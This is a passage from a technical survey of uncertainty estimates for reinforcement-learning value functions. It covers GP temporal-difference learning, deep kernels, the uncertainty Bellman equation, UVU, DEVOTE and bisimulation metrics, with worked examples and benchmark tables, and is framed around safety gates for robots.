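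The original 2003 model assumed that the noise at each step is independent, which is correct only if transitions are deterministic. In *Reinforcement learning with Gaussian processes* (Engel, Mannor and Meir, 2005), the noise at consecutive steps is correlated, with Σ = σ²HHᵀ. For a completed episode, this is equivalent to ordinary GP regression on the total discounted reward that followed each state. Engel and colleagues compared the two versions on a ten-state random walk, with 400 episodes at each setting. Both versions learned the correct values when every step moved right. As the steps became more random, only the 2003 version settled on wrong values. They tested the mean but did not check whether the variance matched the remaining error.

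The 2005 work also extended GPTD to state-action pairs by multiplying a kernel on states by a kernel on actions. A controller needs this version to compare the uncertainty of different actions.

### A variance that ignores the rewards

Like the elliptical score, this variance doesn't depend on the rewards if the kernel is fixed, only on which states the robot has visited. Two logs that cover the same states give the same variance, even if the rewards fit the model in one and contradict it in the other. *Bayesian policy gradient and actor-critic algorithms* (2026) describes the shrinking posterior covariance as "a growing confidence" in the value estimate, but for a given kernel, the covariance shrinks at the same rate whether or not that kernel is right.

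In the maze experiment from the 2005 work, Engel and colleagues gave the values a prior mean of zero and a prior variance of 10, which is a standard deviation of about 3. After 200 episodes, the estimated values were as low as about −60, almost 20 prior standard deviations from zero. This should cast doubt on the prior, yet the contours on the map of posterior variance range only from 0.05 to 0.2. The estimates may still have been good, since plenty of data can overcome a bad prior, but the variance would have been just as small if they were poor.

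The length scale ℓ matters even more, because it determines what counts as near. The robot drove 50 times each at 0.5 and 1.5 metres per second. From these drives, a Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel, prior variance 1 and noise variance 0.1 gives a posterior standard deviation at the untried speed of 1.0 metres per second of 0.18 if ℓ = 1 and 1.00 if ℓ = 0.2. If the wheels resonate at that speed, only the kernel with ℓ = 0.2 gives a useful warning.

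The variance can be trusted under a standard condition, which *SOMBRL* (2025) uses in its proofs about exploration with learned dynamics models. The true function must belong to the kernel's function space, and its norm in that space, which approximately measures how rough the function is, must stay below a known bound. A suitable multiple of the posterior standard deviation then covers the error everywhere with high probability. Value functions in control often violate this condition. For example, the value of driving forward drops abruptly at the top of a staircase, but the function space of a smooth kernel contains no functions with jumps.

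In practice, people usually fit σ_f, ℓ and the noise variance to the data, so the rewards affect the predictive variance, but only through a few global numbers. A staircase in one corner of the building has little influence on a length scale fitted to the whole floor. *Robust and Adaptive Temporal-Difference Learning Using An Ensemble of Gaussian Processes* (2021) instead combines several GP priors, which reduces the dependence on any one kernel but loses the simplicity of a single model.

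### Making the computation affordable

Exact inference factorizes an N × N matrix, where N is the number of data points. The factorization time grows as N³, and each later variance query takes about N² operations. For a log of 20,000 steps, the matrix has 400 million entries.

Sparse methods summarize the N data points with M representative points. Engel and colleagues built up a dictionary as the data arrived, adding a state only if the existing members could not approximate it within a set tolerance. In the maze, the dictionary stopped growing at 150 to 160 state-action pairs, although the agent could have taken up to 20,000 steps. *Sparse Gaussian Process Temporal Difference Learning for Marine Robot Navigation* (2018) applied a sparse version to marine robots. Modern methods usually take time proportional to NM² to train and M² to compute the variance at one point. With N = 20,000 and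 M = 500, both are 1,600 times faster than exact inference. The variance returns to its prior level far from the representative points, so regions they miss still look uncertain.

The other remedy approximates the kernel by a fixed set of random cosine functions, as SNGP does. GPTD then becomes Bayesian linear regression in which φ(x) − γφ(x′) takes the place of φ(x), and the matrix to invert has one row per cosine function however long the log is. For noise of variance one, the result is an elliptical score with

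Λ = λI + Σ(φᵢ − γφᵢ₊₁)(φᵢ − γφᵢ₊₁)ᵀ,

which costs hardly more than the usual one and accounts for ignorance of the next state. It also has SNGP's weakness, that enough data anywhere can remove the uncertainty in a gap.

### Two kernels on a simulated reactor

Chan, Evripidou and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection*, tested the variance of a GP value function directly, then used it to choose control actions. They took data from 100 simulated start-ups of a polymerization reactor under conventional controllers and fitted a sparse GP to the discounted rewards that followed each logged action, which avoids bootstrapped targets. At each step they chose the action that maximized μ − κσ minus a small penalty for changing the controls, where μ and σ are the GP's mean and standard deviation and κ sets the degree of pessimism.

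They tried a squared-exponential kernel and a Matérn kernel, which allows rougher functions. The two performed almost identically on five held-out start-ups. Each explained about 98% of the variation in returns, and its 95% intervals contained 94% of the true returns, very close to the ideal 95%.

The two kernels behaved very differently in control. With κ = 0.5, none of the 15 Matérn runs failed, and none left the region covered by the logs after the first 20 hours. The squared-exponential controllers, with κ anywhere from 0.5 to 2, typically spent all their time after hour 20 outside that region. They needed κ = 3 to stay within it, and even then the reactor settled 2 degrees too warm.

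The held-out start-ups came from the same conventional controllers as the training data, so the coverage test only examined σ where data were plentiful. Predictive intervals normally include noise, so they can have the right width there even if the epistemic part is wrong. A controller that searches for the best action soon evaluates points the logs don't cover, where σ comes almost entirely from the kernel. Chan and colleagues warn that the kernel alone may not explain the difference between the two versions, which also differed in how they chose representative points and in their training schedules. Chan and colleagues picked κ = 3 using the same noise sequences on which they report results.

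Setting κ to zero revealed another problem with the prior. Far from the data, the GP's mean reverts to the average logged return, so the predicted return of an untried action can be higher than that of any action available to the robot or reactor. In 13 of 15 Matérn runs, the controller turned the coolant up to its limit of 400 K, although no logged run had gone above 345 K, and the reactor overheated to more than 550 K. All 15 squared-exponential runs also failed, in less extreme ways.

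A similar study gives weaker evidence about the variance. Li and Lee (2026), in *GP–RL–MPC*, added a GP's estimate of long-run cost to a controller that plans a few steps ahead in a simulated chemical reactor. The tracking error fell to 0.19 of the baseline with a penalty of three standard deviations, to 0.54 with no penalty, and to 0.71 with a bonus for uncertainty. But only the runs with the penalty rejected any new policy that performed worse than the last accepted one, and such screening would help with any score. The experiment also does not compare the GP's standard deviation with the actual error of the cost estimate.

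### When a network supplies the kernel

None of these kernels is much use on camera images, where straight-line distance means little. A deep kernel first passes the input through a network h and then applies an ordinary kernel to the features: k(x,x′) = k₀(h(x),h(x′)). The usual way to train it is to maximize the marginal likelihood, the probability that the GP assigns to the observed targets y, over the network's weights and the kernel's settings together. Up to a constant, its logarithm is

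−½yᵀA⁻¹y − ½log|A|, where A = K + σ²I.

The first term rewards a close fit, and the second penalizes kernels flexible enough to produce many different functions. With only a few settings to choose, the balance between the two terms usually guards against overfitting. Ober and colleagues (2021) showed in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* that this safeguard can fail when the settings include all the weights of a network. The deep kernel can then overfit worse than the same kind of network trained in the ordinary way, without a GP.

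The cause is the second term, which increases as inputs become more correlated. For two states with prior variance 1 and correlation ρ, ignoring noise, it equals −½log(1 − ρ²), which is 0 for uncorrelated states, 0.83 for ρ = 0.9 and 1.96 for ρ = 0.99. The first term counteracts this only to the extent that the two states' targets differ. According to *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models* (2024), the marginal likelihood ends up correlating all the data points, including those that have no reason to be correlated.

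This is the pressure toward feature collapse that van Amersfoort and colleagues found in networks trained with a GP. Suppose the corridor, with 100 samples, and the loading bay, with one, have similar values in building A. Merging their features improves the training objective, and the 100 corridor samples then count as evidence about the loading bay. In the elliptical example, the loading bay's score would drop from 0.71 to 0.10. The second term does not reveal this, because the merger improves it. *Meta-learning Adaptive Deep Kernel Gaussian Processes for Molecular Property Prediction* (2022) makes the same point about small datasets, where a deep kernel can overfit while appearing to have low complexity.

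The remedies mostly limit the marginal likelihood's effect on the network. Training on small random batches reduces the overfitting, and averaging over many possible network weights, instead of choosing the best ones, can avoid it but takes more computation. *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (Wilson, Hu, Salakhutdinov and colleagues, 2025), a reply to Ober and colleagues, lists other ways to train a deep kernel, including pretraining the network and freezing it. A frozen network cannot overfit the marginal likelihood, though it can still lack the features that matter. Spectral normalization, which both SNGP and the deep-kernel method DUE use, limits feature collapse directly.

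### Deep kernels and deep GPs in reinforcement learning

*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) uses deep kernels for the dynamics model instead of the value function. Its exploration bonus is the expected information gain, which is the expected reduction in uncertainty about the model from the next observation. For a GP with one output, the bonus is ½log(1 + σ²/σ_n²), where σ² is the posterior variance and σ_n² is the noise variance, so noise that the model already accounts for does not increase the bonus. The agent uses the learned model to plan toward states where it expects to learn the most.

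The information gain provably goes to zero as data accumulate, at the rate n^(−1/(2 + D/α)), where D is the number of inputs and α is the smoothness of the true dynamics. For the simulated ant robot, with 27 state variables and 8 motor commands, and α = 2, halving this quantity would take about 740,000 times as much data. Real dynamics may be much easier to learn than this worst case.

Caron and colleagues compared a sparse GP, a sparse deep kernel and an ensemble of networks, using the same planner, on a chain of 50 states. The agent starts near one end, which has a reward of 0.001, and must reach the other end for a reward of 1. The GP and the deep kernel did only marginally better than the ensemble on the share of states visited and the reward collected. The paper does not compare their variances with the actual prediction errors, and a short chain has few important states that a deep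 kernel could confuse. The paper's results on a noisy version of Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car must rock its way up a hill, come from ensembles. When the noise varied by state, agents using the information-gain bonus solved the task in 18 of 20 runs, compared with 8 of 20 for a bonus that combined noise with epistemic uncertainty.

A deep GP replaces the neural network in a deep kernel with layers of sparse GPs, each layer feeding the next. *Deep Gaussian Process Proximal Policy Optimization* (Van der Lende and Cardenas-Cartagena, 2025) used one for both the policy and the value function in PPO, a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small, limited steps. Each GP had 128 representative points. The method, GPPO, samples from its distribution over values when estimating how good an action was, so that uncertain states lead to more varied updates and more exploration.

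At the end of training on Walker2D, a simulated two-legged walker, GPPO reached a return of 2,525 and ordinary PPO reached 742. On Humanoid, a more complex simulated body, GPPO did worse, reaching 248 while PPO reached 350. These figures summarize three training runs. GPPO's settings came from an automated search and PPO's were published ones, so tuning may explain some of GPPO's advantage on Walker2D. GPPO took about 14 milliseconds to choose an action, compared with 2 for PPO, and its training updates took roughly five to nine times as long.

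The paper describes GPPO's uncertainty estimates as well calibrated, but the experiments measure only return and policy entropy (how widely the policy spreads its actions). On Humanoid, the entropy fell almost to zero while the return stayed below PPO's. Van der Lende and Cardenas-Cartagena attribute this to a low setting for the term that rewards entropy, so the entropy depends on a training choice as well as on the agent's epistemic uncertainty. The value variance is also a flawed measure of epistemic uncertainty, because GPPO fits it to targets that contain the network's own value estimates and because it includes noise in the returns.

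The GPPO experiments came close to a proper test of the uncertainty score by running the trained controllers under the moon's gravity. A good score should rise sharply there, but the paper reports only returns. On Walker2D, GPPO's return fell from 1,611 to 480, while PPO's rose from 655 to 914. On Humanoid, both returns improved, GPPO's from 287 to 626 and PPO's from 300 to 499.

Van der Lende, Ferrao and Müller-Hof (2025), in *Evaluating Uncertainty in Deep Gaussian Processes*, compared deep GPs with ensembles of networks on ordinary prediction tasks, using one regression and one classification dataset. The variant that GPPO uses was well calibrated on data like its training data. When they altered the input features to simulate a change of conditions, the ensembles degraded less in both accuracy and calibration.

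## Carrying local novelty into long-horizon value uncertainty

An elliptical or nearest-neighbour score stays low for a familiar lift even if the lift leads to a floor the robot has never visited. GPTD's variance reflects the unknown floor, but GPTD relies on a kernel chosen in advance. The methods below aim for the same effect with ordinary value networks.

### The uncertainty Bellman equation

*The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration* (O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues, 2018) derived a recursion that passes uncertainty back from later states to earlier ones. Suppose the robot has a Bayesian posterior over the mean rewards and transition probabilities in its building. Each draw from this posterior describes one plausible building, with its own values under a given policy. The variance of those values across draws is the epistemic uncertainty about value.

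In the simplest case, each state s has one known successor s′. A single draw then satisfies Q̂(s) = r̂(s) + γQ̂(s′). If the uncertainty about the reward is independent of the uncertainty about later values, their variances add. Multiplying a quantity by γ multiplies its variance by γ², so

Var Q̂(s) = Var r̂(s) + γ² Var Q̂(s′).

When the next state is random, Q̂(s) depends on an average over next states. O'Donoghue and colleagues use the fact that the variance of such an average is at most the average of the variances. Uncertainty about the transition probabilities adds more variance, which they bound by letting the next values be as large as any value could be. The result, in discounted form, is

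W(s) = u(s) + γ²·E[W(s′)].

Here u(s) is the local variance, which depends only on the data about rewards and transitions at s. The expectation is over the policy's actions and the posterior mean transition probabilities. The equation has the same form as the Bellman equation for values, with variance in place of reward and γ² in place of γ, so a learner can solve it with its usual value-learning method.

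Suppose the robot goes from corridor to lift to upper floor, where the trip ends. With γ = 0.9 and local variances of 0.01, 0.01 and 1, working backwards gives:

- Upper floor: W = 1.
- Lift: W = 0.01 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.82.
- Corridor: W = 0.01 + 0.81 × 0.82 ≈ 0.67.

The corridor's local standard deviation is 0.1, but its propagated standard deviation, √W, is 0.82. With a threshold of 0.5, a gate on the local standard deviation would let the robot enter the lift, while a gate on √W would stop it in the corridor.

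O'Donoghue and colleagues prove that W is at least the posterior variance of the value. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, a fixed policy, and mean rewards within a known range. It also assumes that no state recurs within an episode and that the unknowns at different states are independent.

### An upper bound and an exact version

The bound can be loose. Suppose the robot knows that the lift goes to the upper floor on one trip in ten, and otherwise to a basement whose value it knows exactly. The upper floor then contributes a tenth of its value to the average, and so a hundredth of its variance. The true variance at the lift is 0.01 + 0.81 × 0.01 ≈ 0.018. The uncertainty Bellman equation averages the variances instead and gives 0.01 + 0.81 × 0.1 = 0.091, about five times the true variance.

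Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions*, removed this gap by changing the local term. For known rewards, theirs is γ² times

Var[V̄(s′)] − E[Var V(s′)].

V̄ is the posterior mean value, and the first part is its variance over next states under the average transition probabilities. The second part computes the variance over next states within each plausible building, using that building's own values, and averages the results over buildings. Subtracting the second part removes the spread that comes from chance rather than ignorance. In the lift example, the difference is −0.09. Scaling it by 0.81 and adding the reward's variance gives a local term of 0.01 − 0.81 × 0.09 ≈ −0.063, and the recursion then returns exactly 0.018.

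A negative local variance compensates for the recursion's averaging of variances. In a small example from Luis and colleagues, the exact variance is 15.7, while an earlier bound gives 21.3, which is 36% too high. Zhou and colleagues published that bound in 2020, and it is already tighter than the one from O'Donoghue and colleagues.

The equality holds only if no state recurs and the transitions at different states are independent. Function approximation violates independence, because training a network on one state changes its predictions for others. Luis and colleagues found that their recursion could then return negative variances, so in practice they usually clip the local term at zero, which makes the result an upper bound again. Their version for continuous control also relies on an ensemble of dynamics models and a matching ensemble of value networks. In grid worlds with hard-to-find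 rewards, exploring with the new local term led to less regret than exploring with the older bound.

An upper bound is useful for a gate because it errs towards false alarms. The exact variance describes uncertainty about the *average* outcome, so it can be small even when one trip in ten ends on a floor the robot has never seen. At the lift, the standard deviation is only 0.13. A gate may therefore need to check the local scores of states the robot could reach, as well as the uncertainty of the value.

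### Adding variances or adding penalties

PEVI and similar methods subtract a penalty proportional to a standard deviation at every step, and the value function adds these penalties up. Over ten undiscounted steps with independent errors of standard deviation 1, penalties of one standard deviation each sum to 10. The standard deviation of the total error is only √10 ≈ 3.2, because the variances of independent errors add.

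O'Donoghue and colleagues show how this can distort a choice between two actions. One leads to a single uncertain reward, and the other leads to a chain of H states, each with 1/H of that reward's variance. After equally many tries, the two actions have equally uncertain values, but summing standard deviations makes the chain's bonus √H times larger. An agent would have to try the chain H times as often for the bonuses to match. In a simulation with H = 10, where the single reward was better, an agent using W learned this quickly, while an agent using the summed bonus took much longer.

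Adding standard deviations is correct, however, when the errors have a common cause. Suppose the robot misjudges the cost of driving on a wet floor by the same unknown amount at each of ten steps. The total error then has a standard deviation of 10, so √W, at 3.2, is no longer an upper bound. Adding the time step to the state, a standard way to ensure that no state recurs, doesn't help, because ten laps over the same wet patch become ten different states that still share one unknown cost. Neural networks are likely to make such errors because they apply what they learned in one state to many others.

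### The recursion on Atari games

O'Donoghue and colleagues added the recursion to DQN, a standard value-learning network for Atari games. They computed the local term as an elliptical score on the network's last hidden layer, and trained a small extra output to learn W from it. Training this output did not change the rest of the network. The agent added random noise to each action's value estimate in proportion to √W, then chose the action with the highest total. The extra output slowed training by only about 10%.

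They ran each method three times on 57 games, for 200 million frames per run. Ordinary DQN's median score was 79% of an expert human's. Adding the square root of the local score to the reward gave 77%, while learning W gave 95%. A version that collected local uncertainty over 150 steps before each update reached 126%. It scored higher than every other method in 32 games and surpassed the human score in 35, compared with 21 for DQN. Its mean score was lower than DQN's, but one game with an extreme score dominated the means.

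Both methods started from the same local score, so the comparison with the reward bonus suggests that propagating variances helped. But they also chose actions differently, and the bonus agent still needed purely random moves, so propagation may not explain the whole difference.

These results give little support for treating W as a variance. O'Donoghue and colleagues acknowledge that the Atari setting violates the theorem's assumptions, because states can recur, the policy keeps changing, and the network only approximates both the local term and the solution. The matrix used to compute the elliptical score also accumulated feature vectors while the features were still changing. A parameter search set the multiplier on √W to 0.01, whereas the theory for counted visits would make it at least as large as the largest possible value.

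### Passing a distribution through the value network

A controller with a dynamics model can instead start from uncertainty about the next state. Akgül, Haußmann and Kandemir (2024) introduce a method called MOMBO in *Deterministic Uncertainty Propagation for Improved Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*. It passes the model's predicted mean and variance for the next state through the value network, layer by layer.

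A linear layer with weights θ turns a mean μ into θᵀμ plus a constant, and variances σ² into (θ²)ᵀσ², squaring each weight. The usual activation function, max(0, x), has a known mean and variance when x is Gaussian. For example, an input with mean 0 and variance 1 becomes an output with mean 0.40 and variance 0.34. MOMBO treats this output as Gaussian again and continues to the next layer. At the end it has a mean μ_Q and standard deviation σ_Q for the next state's value, and it trains the network towards the pessimistic target

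r + γμ_Q − βγσ_Q.

This takes about as much computation as two passes through the network, while an earlier method, MOBILE, estimates the same spread from ten sampled next states. The drawback is that MOMBO ignores correlations between units in a layer. If two units carry the same uncertain quantity with variance 1, their sum has a variance of 4 and their difference has a variance of 0, but MOMBO assigns both a variance of 2.

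MOMBO is not a single-model estimator, because its dynamics model is an ensemble. Its σ_Q also excludes the value network's own uncertainty. If the dynamics model predicts with high confidence that the lift will open onto the upper floor, the penalty for that step is small, even if the value network's estimates there are unreliable. Pessimism must then come from later steps, where the dynamics model's predictions become less certain. Each target subtracts a standard deviation, so these penalties add up as they do in PEVI.

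Akgül and colleagues measured how often the penalty was at least as large as the actual error in the target, using 12 datasets logged from simulated robots. The guarantee for pessimistic methods requires the penalty to be this large for every state and action, with high probability. On average, it was large enough 41% of the time for MOMBO, 33% for MOBILE and 6% for MOPO, which penalizes the dynamics model's uncertainty at each step without passing it through the value network. MOMBO exceeded 50% on only four datasets. These figures depend on both the uncertainty score and the multiplier β. MOMBO also learned faster than MOBILE, but its final return was no higher, averaging 79.5 against MOBILE's 79.8.

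### Learning the values of an invented task

Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties*, obtain propagated uncertainty from one network with several outputs, together with a fixed random network. Their method, UVU, resembles random network distillation, which trains a network to copy a fixed random one and treats the remaining error as novelty. UVU instead treats the random network g as the value function of an invented task. The reward that makes this true is

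r_g = g(s,a) − γg(s′,a′),

where a′ is the action the policy would take next. A trained network ĝ then learns values from r_g in the usual way, and the score is the squared difference between ĝ and g. If the data cover the policy's whole route, ĝ can recover g. If the route leaves the data, nothing determines ĝ beyond that point, and the error passes back to earlier states.

In a table with one entry per state, each familiar state's error is γ times the average error at the next state. If the error is 1 on the unvisited upper floor, it is 0.9 in the lift and 0.81 in the corridor. The squares are 1, 0.81 and 0.66, almost the same as W in the three-state chain. For the lift that goes up once in ten trips, the error is 0.09 and its square is 0.008. This equals the exact variance of 0.018 minus the reward's 0.01, because UVU averages signed errors before squaring them. A single random error can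 be close to zero by chance, so UVU averages the squared errors over several outputs.

Zanger and colleagues prove that, for infinitely wide networks, half the expected squared error equals the variance of an ensemble of value networks that differ only in their random starting weights. A model with M outputs gives an estimate with the same distribution as the sample variance of M + 1 separate networks. The proof assumes a fixed dataset, a fixed policy and infinitesimally small training steps, and it does not cover feature learning. It also relates UVU to the ensemble's variance, not to the true error. Like GPTD's variance with a fixed kernel, the score does not depend on the real rewards. *An NTK Theory Approach to UCB Estimation in Semi-gradient TD Learning* (Wu, van der Vaart and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory of very wide networks to derive an upper confidence bound on the learned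 values directly, and shows that a network can estimate this bound.

Zanger and colleagues tested UVU on a task that resembles deferral. An agent in a small grid world must open a door of a given colour. Its training data came from a policy that was expert in most cases but always failed in some, for example when the door was on the north wall. Before each episode, the agent could reject a fixed number of colours, and then had to attempt one of the others. On the largest grids, average returns were:

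| Basis for rejecting tasks | Average return |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 3.39 |
| Ensemble of 3 | 4.64 |
| Ensemble of 15 | 6.09 |
| Ensemble of 35 | 6.53 |
| UVU | 6.72 |

UVU performed about as well as the ensemble of 35 across all six grid sizes. Rejection based on random network distillation did worse than random choice at every size, although a variant with an added prior came much closer to UVU.

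Because the number of rejections was fixed, the agent only had to rank the tasks, without setting a threshold for acceptable uncertainty. Most combinations of task and grid appeared in the data, so the test covered gaps left by a flawed demonstrator rather than a new environment such as building B.

### DEVOTE

*Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) examines what goes wrong when a network has to learn real values and uncertainty together. Its method, DEVOTE, adds a fixed random function g, the prior, to a trainable network. Training cancels g where there is data, and what remains elsewhere serves as uncertainty. DEVOTE has eight versions of g, selected by an index z, and measures the spread of the predictions across them, so it is closer to a small ensemble than to a single prediction.

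The usual choice for g is a random neural network, but Diaz-Bone and colleagues found that such networks were nearly straight lines over the range of a one-dimensional test problem. Cancelling a straight line at two clusters of data also cancels it in the gap between them. They use a sum of random cosines instead:

g(x,z) = √(2/m) Σᵢ cos(ωᵢᵀx + bᵢ).

Each z has its own m frequencies ωᵢ and offsets bᵢ. With many cosines, g behaves like a random draw from a Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel. The frequencies set the length scale ℓ.

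On eight ordinary regression datasets, cosine priors with ℓ = 0.25 detected unfamiliar, badly predicted inputs with a mean AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.75 for random-network priors and 0.73 for a standard ensemble. But uncertainty correlated less with the size of the error for both kinds of prior (0.18) than for the ensemble (0.30).

Value learning adds another problem. If Q = f + g, where f is the trainable part, the usual training target makes f learn from the altered reward

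r + γg(s′,a′,z) − g(s,a,z).

Suppose that moving from the corridor to the lift has a real reward of 0, and that g is 0.8 in the corridor and −0.5 in the lift. With γ = 0.9, f learns as though the reward were −1.25. An ideal learner would cancel these false rewards exactly, but a real network makes errors, which bootstrapping spreads to other states. UVU uses the same false reward with the opposite sign, but learns from it separately, so it can't distort the real value estimates.

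DEVOTE also separates the two. It splits the trainable part into three networks, each with its own training objective:

- The base network learns values from the real reward alone.
- The corrector learns to output −g on the data, so that corrector plus g is close to zero there.
- The residual network learns the discounted sum of what the corrector will fail to cancel at later states.

If the networks are expressive enough, a solution to the separated problem also solves the original one. The separation prevents one network from compensating for another's errors. The uncertain part of Q then becomes a value function whose reward is the uncancelled prior. This is much like the uncertainty Bellman equation, but without a dynamics model.

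Diaz-Bone and colleagues compared this uncertainty with actual value errors on Cartpole, where a cart must swing up and balance a pole. They froze a partly trained policy and trained only the value networks, with either the joint or the separated objective, using three random seeds and five length scales. They chose six configurations of the cart and pole, from common to very rare, and tested each at 20 angular velocities of the pole. They used the average return of 16 simulated runs from each resulting point as its true value. To compute the AUROC, they labeled the third of the points most similar to the policy's usual states as familiar and the least similar third as unfamiliar.

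The separated objective gave a higher AUROC and a stronger correlation between uncertainty and value error across the length scales, and its value estimates were more accurate. Diaz-Bone and colleagues plot these measures without tabulating them. In the states they examined in detail, uncertainty was nearly uniform under the joint objective, while under the separated one it was low where the policy often went and higher elsewhere. Both versions still predicted values poorly in some rarely visited states, and the true value sometimes lay more than one predicted standard deviation from the estimate.

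On a simulated running robot with more state variables, the separated objective improved both measures only when the length scale ℓ was at least 2.5. The choice of ℓ also affected exploration, where DEVOTE matched or beat every competing method in five environments. The researchers chose ℓ by trying several values in each environment, and the best was 1 in a two-dimensional maze and 7.5 for the running robot. In these exploration runs, DEVOTE propagated the absolute value of the uncancelled prior instead of its signed value. This worked better as a bonus, but errors of opposite sign no longer cancel, so the result is not a variance.

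Choosing ℓ for a gate requires states with known value errors, including some outside the training data. How well the robot explores can't be the criterion. But on a real robot, the gate is supposed to prevent it from reaching states outside that data.

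## Distances based on how states behave

Every score so far depends on a distance that somebody chose or a network learned. Suppose building B has new wallpaper, and a cable lies across one of its corridors. A score based on pixel distance flags the wallpaper but may miss the cable. Backgrounds fill between 93% and 99.7% of the pixels in the simulated control tasks that Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) used for *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*. A behavioural metric instead treats two states as close if they bring similar rewards and lead to similar futures.

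### Bisimulation metrics

Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and leads, with the same probabilities, to states that are themselves bisimilar. This is too strict to be much use, since a tiny difference in one probability breaks it. In 2004, Ferns, Panangaden and Precup softened it into a distance, the bisimulation metric:

d(s,t) = maxₐ { |r(s,a) − r(t,a)| + γW_d(P(·|s,a), P(·|t,a)) }.

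W_d is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions over next states, which is the smallest average distance d that can be achieved by pairing outcomes of one distribution with outcomes of the other. Although d appears on both sides of the definition, there is exactly one solution. Applying the right-hand side repeatedly, starting from d = 0 everywhere, converges to that solution, and each round multiplies the remaining error by at most γ.

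The maximum over actions is hard to compute when actions are continuous, and it counts differences between actions that no sensible policy would take. Castro's policy-dependent version from 2020 averages over the actions of one policy π instead:

d^π(s,t) = |r^π(s) − r^π(t)| + γW_{d^π}(P^π(·|s), P^π(·|t)).

Suppose the robot's policy is to always drive forward, which earns no reward in itself. γ is 0.9, and the trip ends at the next state with a delivery (+10) or a crash (−100).

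- Old wallpaper and new wallpaper: both corridors lead to a delivery, so the distance is 0.
- Clear corridor and corridor with a cable: the cable topples the robot one time in five. A delivery and a crash are 110 apart, and the best pairing matches them up a fifth of the time, so the distance is 0.9 × 0.2 × 110 = 19.8.

The two versions can give different distances. If one corridor has an open staircase on the left, where turning left carries a penalty of 100, the original metric puts it at least 100 away from a corridor where turning left is harmless. The policy-dependent distance is 0 because the policy never turns left. That distance is adequate while the robot follows the policy, but not if a wheel slips or someone updates the policy.

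Averaging over the policy's own choices can also hide differences. *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three states. In two of them, the policy picks at random between an action with reward 0 and one with reward 1. In the third, the reward is always 0.5. The average reward is 0.5 in every state, so the policy-dependent distance between any two of them is 0, even though the policy takes different actions in them. Zhang and colleagues compare rewards action by action before averaging, which separates the first two states by about 0.59 if γ is 0.9. The drawback is that a state where the policy acts at random then has a nonzero distance from itself, so its novelty score would not be zero even if it were in the training data.

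### Why the distance bounds differences in value

The attraction of these metrics is that, for any policy π,

|V^π(s) − V^π(t)| ≤ d^π(s,t).

The proof is by induction on the number of steps left. With no steps left, all values and distances are zero, so the bound holds. Suppose it holds with n steps left. With n + 1 steps left, the values of s and t differ by at most the difference in immediate reward plus γ times the difference in the average value of the next state. For any way of pairing up the next states, the difference in average value is at most the average difference in value within pairs, which is at most the average distance within pairs. The pairing with the smallest average distance gives the Wasserstein term, and the sum is then the definition of d^π. The original metric bounds differences in optimal value in the same way.

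In the example, the clear corridor is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the corridor with the cable is worth 0.9 × (8 − 20) = −10.8. The difference is 19.8, which equals the distance. In other cases the bound can be loose, because differences that cancel in the value add up in the distance. For example, a reward of 1 now is worth the same as a reward of 1.11 one step later, but a state that gives the first and a state that gives the second are 2 apart.

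### From a metric to a novelty score

The obvious novelty score is the distance from a new state-action pair to the nearest pair in the dataset:

d_D(s,a) = min over (ŝ,â) in the data of d(s,a; ŝ,â).

If d were exact, d_D would be much better than an ordinary novelty score, because the new pair's value would differ from its nearest neighbour's by at most d_D.

But computing the exact distance to a new state requires the rewards and transition probabilities there, which are unknown. A network has to estimate them from the state's appearance, and feature collapse can give a corridor with a cable the same features as a clear one. The bound holds for the true distance but isn't guaranteed to hold for a distance computed from these estimates.

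### Offline learning with a learned distance

Dadashi, Rezaeifar and colleagues (2021) built such a score in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pseudometric Learning*. (A pseudometric is a distance that can be zero between two different points.) Their method, PLOFF, needs no ensemble for its score. A network Φ turns each state-action pair into a vector, and the distance between two pairs is the straight-line distance between their vectors. Training draws two logged steps at random and minimizes

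(‖Φ(s₁,a₁) − Φ(s₂,a₂)‖ − |r₁ − r₂| − γ‖Ψ(s₁′) − Ψ(s₂′)‖)².

A second network, Ψ, gives the distance between two states. It learns to match the distance under Φ when the robot takes the same action in both states, averaged over 256 randomly sampled actions.

Using random actions simplifies the mathematics but weakens the distance's link to value. The distance limits how much two pairs can differ in value if the robot acts at random afterwards, but a trained policy does not act at random. A difference that appears only after one particular sequence of ten moves, with four options for each move, gets a weight of about one in a million. The convergence proof also requires a deterministic environment. If rewards are random, two samples from the same state can differ, and the loss would count this noise as distance.

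During policy learning, PLOFF adds a bonus proportional to Q(s,a)·exp(−βd_D(s,a)), which shrinks as an action moves away from the data and so works much like a penalty on unfamiliar actions. Searching up to two million logged steps for the nearest neighbour of every action would be slow, so Dadashi and colleagues first listed the nearest stored states for each state in the dataset, which took up to a couple of hours on about 50 processors. This works because offline training only evaluates new actions in logged states. A gate would encounter new states, so it would have to search while the robot is running.

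PLOFF was tested on 24 datasets from D4RL, a standard collection of logs from simulated robots, with ten training runs on each. D4RL's scale sets a random policy at 0 and an expert at 100. The tests also included a variant that kept the same bonus but used the straight-line distance between raw states and actions. CQL, a leading method at the time, lowers the estimated values of actions outside the data without measuring any distance.

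| Method | Mean score, locomotion | Mean score, hand manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 7.3 | −0.6 |
| Bonus with plain distance | 47.0 | 43.2 |
| PLOFF | 48.0 | 45.0 |
| CQL | 52.3 | 40.3 |

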